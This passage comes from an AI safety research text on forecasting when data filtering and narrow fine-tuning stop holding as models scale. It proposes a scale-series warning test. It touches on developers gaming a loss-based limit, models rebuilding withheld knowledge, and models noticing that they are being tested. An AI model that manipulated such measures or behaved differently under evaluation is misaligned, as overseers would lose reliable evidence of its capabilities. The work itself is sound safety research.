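Forecasters also have to state which variable they expect failure to depend on. Parameter count is a poor choice, because newer models can do much more than older ones of the same size. Training compute is a better choice for filtering, because the slowdown from filtering is a ratio of compute. But compute has to be adjusted for efficiency, and the adjustment differs between small and large runs.

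Pretraining loss reflects both scale and efficiency. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives 60% has a loss of 0.51. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed using loss for safety standards and argued for it as a measure that developers could share.

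Good experimental evidence supports using loss to forecast the effect of a filter. When Marosi and Antal withheld 90% of the examples of replies to check, the delay measured in loss changed by at most 0.03 nats for each tenfold increase in model size, so they could measure the effect in small models and apply it to large ones. On web text, results from models with up to 1 billion parameters predicted the delays of six skills at 7 billion with an average error of 0.058 nats. However, the loss has to exclude the withheld subject, or the filter itself will raise it. Each prediction also started from the results of an unfiltered model of the larger size, which a developer who filters every large model would not have.

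Dates are the least reliable choice for these forecasts, because the rate at which loss falls can change abruptly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures for the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. If a filter delayed a skill until loss had fallen by a further 0.1, the delay would last four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one. A forecast made in 2025 by extending the trend over time would therefore have been badly wrong, even with perfect knowledge of the filter.

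Extending the new rate would also be risky. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the research accumulated over that time all at once. If so, some of the steep fall is catching up and will not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports concerns that the data may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, and that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. He doubts the second, though OpenAI has acknowledged that the code sample is small.

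Other measures of progress change speed at other times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three of four metrics, all except a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models sped up about twofold, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. A single industry trend hides this difference in timing, so a forecast for one company's filter should use that company's own record.

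Loss also has a serious gap, because it does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Changes after pretraining can have a large effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. METR has suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This might explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two indexes of capability did not. A filter that works on one model could therefore fail on another with the same loss if the second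 reasons for longer or uses tools better.

Companies could also manipulate the measure if crossing a limit had consequences. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z and so has an infinite loss on ordinary text. Auditors would catch that but might miss subtler manipulation.

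For filtering, it makes most sense to forecast failure in terms of loss on a fixed set of text that excludes the withheld subject, and to compare only models from the same developer. Loss doesn't capture everything, so the finished model also has to be tested directly, at high reasoning effort and with tools. The date should be estimated last, as a range calculated from several plausible rates of progress.

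### Attempts to predict generalisation before training

Several groups have tried to predict the effects of training, mostly for fine-tuning. The largest attempt is *Alignment Forecasting*, a 2026 benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether a given dataset will cause a given failure in a given model, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Leading language models were not good at answering these questions without help. *Alignment Forecasting* also tests a method that gives the forecaster the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same data, which is close to what a forecast based on scale would do. Even imperfect forecasts helped a language model identify problematic training data more accurately.

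Predicting how training on one trait affects another seems to be harder still. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted whether training it on one trait would raise or lower another. It got the direction right 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 got it right 64% of the time in a related experiment. Claude's forecasts had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.35 with the actual results. An OpenAI model did much better, at 86%, on the datasets that Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues found, but their search had already selected datasets with a marked side effect.

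Memorisation is more predictable than transfer. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier on the results of one fine-tuning run, and the classifier also worked for other subjects, model families and sizes. The share of text that models memorised followed a power law in model size. These results could help researchers estimate how much of an apparent gain in transfer comes from a larger model memorising more, though they don't forecast transfer itself.

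Marosi and Antal's chess and web-text predictions remain the most successful of these forecasts, probably because they concern one well-defined skill and vary only the amount of data withheld. Nobody appears to have published a forecast of the transfer radius itself and then checked it against a larger model.

### A usable warning test

A developer could run such a check by starting with a set of relations, each with test cases at four or five surface distances that people have rated in advance. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a research agenda, proposes pairing a narrow set of training data with a test of some broader trait, which would be a suitable building block. The relations and distances must stay the same from one model to the next, because if the test gets easier or harder, nobody can tell whether the radius has changed.

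The developer then trains a series of models that differ only in scale, with several seeds at each size, and tests them at fixed levels of reasoning effort, with and without tools. What the series measures depends on the failure:

| Failure | What to train at each size | What to measure at each distance |
|---|---|---|
| The model rebuilds withheld knowledge | A filtered and an unfiltered model | Success on tasks that need the withheld subject |
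| A narrow lesson spreads too far | Models that have learned the narrow lesson equally well, and controls trained on harmless data | How often the unwanted behaviour appears |
| A safety lesson spreads too little | Models trained on the rule in a few settings | How often the model breaks the rule when it is able to |

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) offers a template for testing lessons that spread too far. It applies one procedure to eight models and 13 datasets, uses matched harmless datasets as controls, and separates real changes in behaviour from a general loss of ability. A test of a safety lesson has to score what the model does in a long task rather than its answers to direct questions, and record how often the model suspects it is being tested.

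Before training the next model, the developer sets a threshold and publishes a forecast. Suppose the threshold for a filter is 50% success on the most distant tasks, and four models, each with ten times the compute of the last, score 5%, 9%, 15% and 25%. The odds of success rise about 1.85-fold at each step, so the forecast is 38% for the fifth model and 53% for the sixth. The developer should also record a rival forecast, such as a sudden jump, and how likely each forecast is. If the fifth model scored 37%, that would support the steady trend and leave one generation to replace the filter. If it scored 60%, the forecast would have failed and the model would already be past the threshold, so a replacement should be ready before the fifth model finishes training.

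Developers would have to run most of this on harmless subjects, such as a programming language or a game, because they cannot safely publish graded tasks on building weapons. A government institute or another trusted evaluator could then run a private test on the dangerous subject to check whether the harmless series predicts the right order of magnitude. If it does not, the developer should rely on the private test alone and treat each new model as having no forecast.
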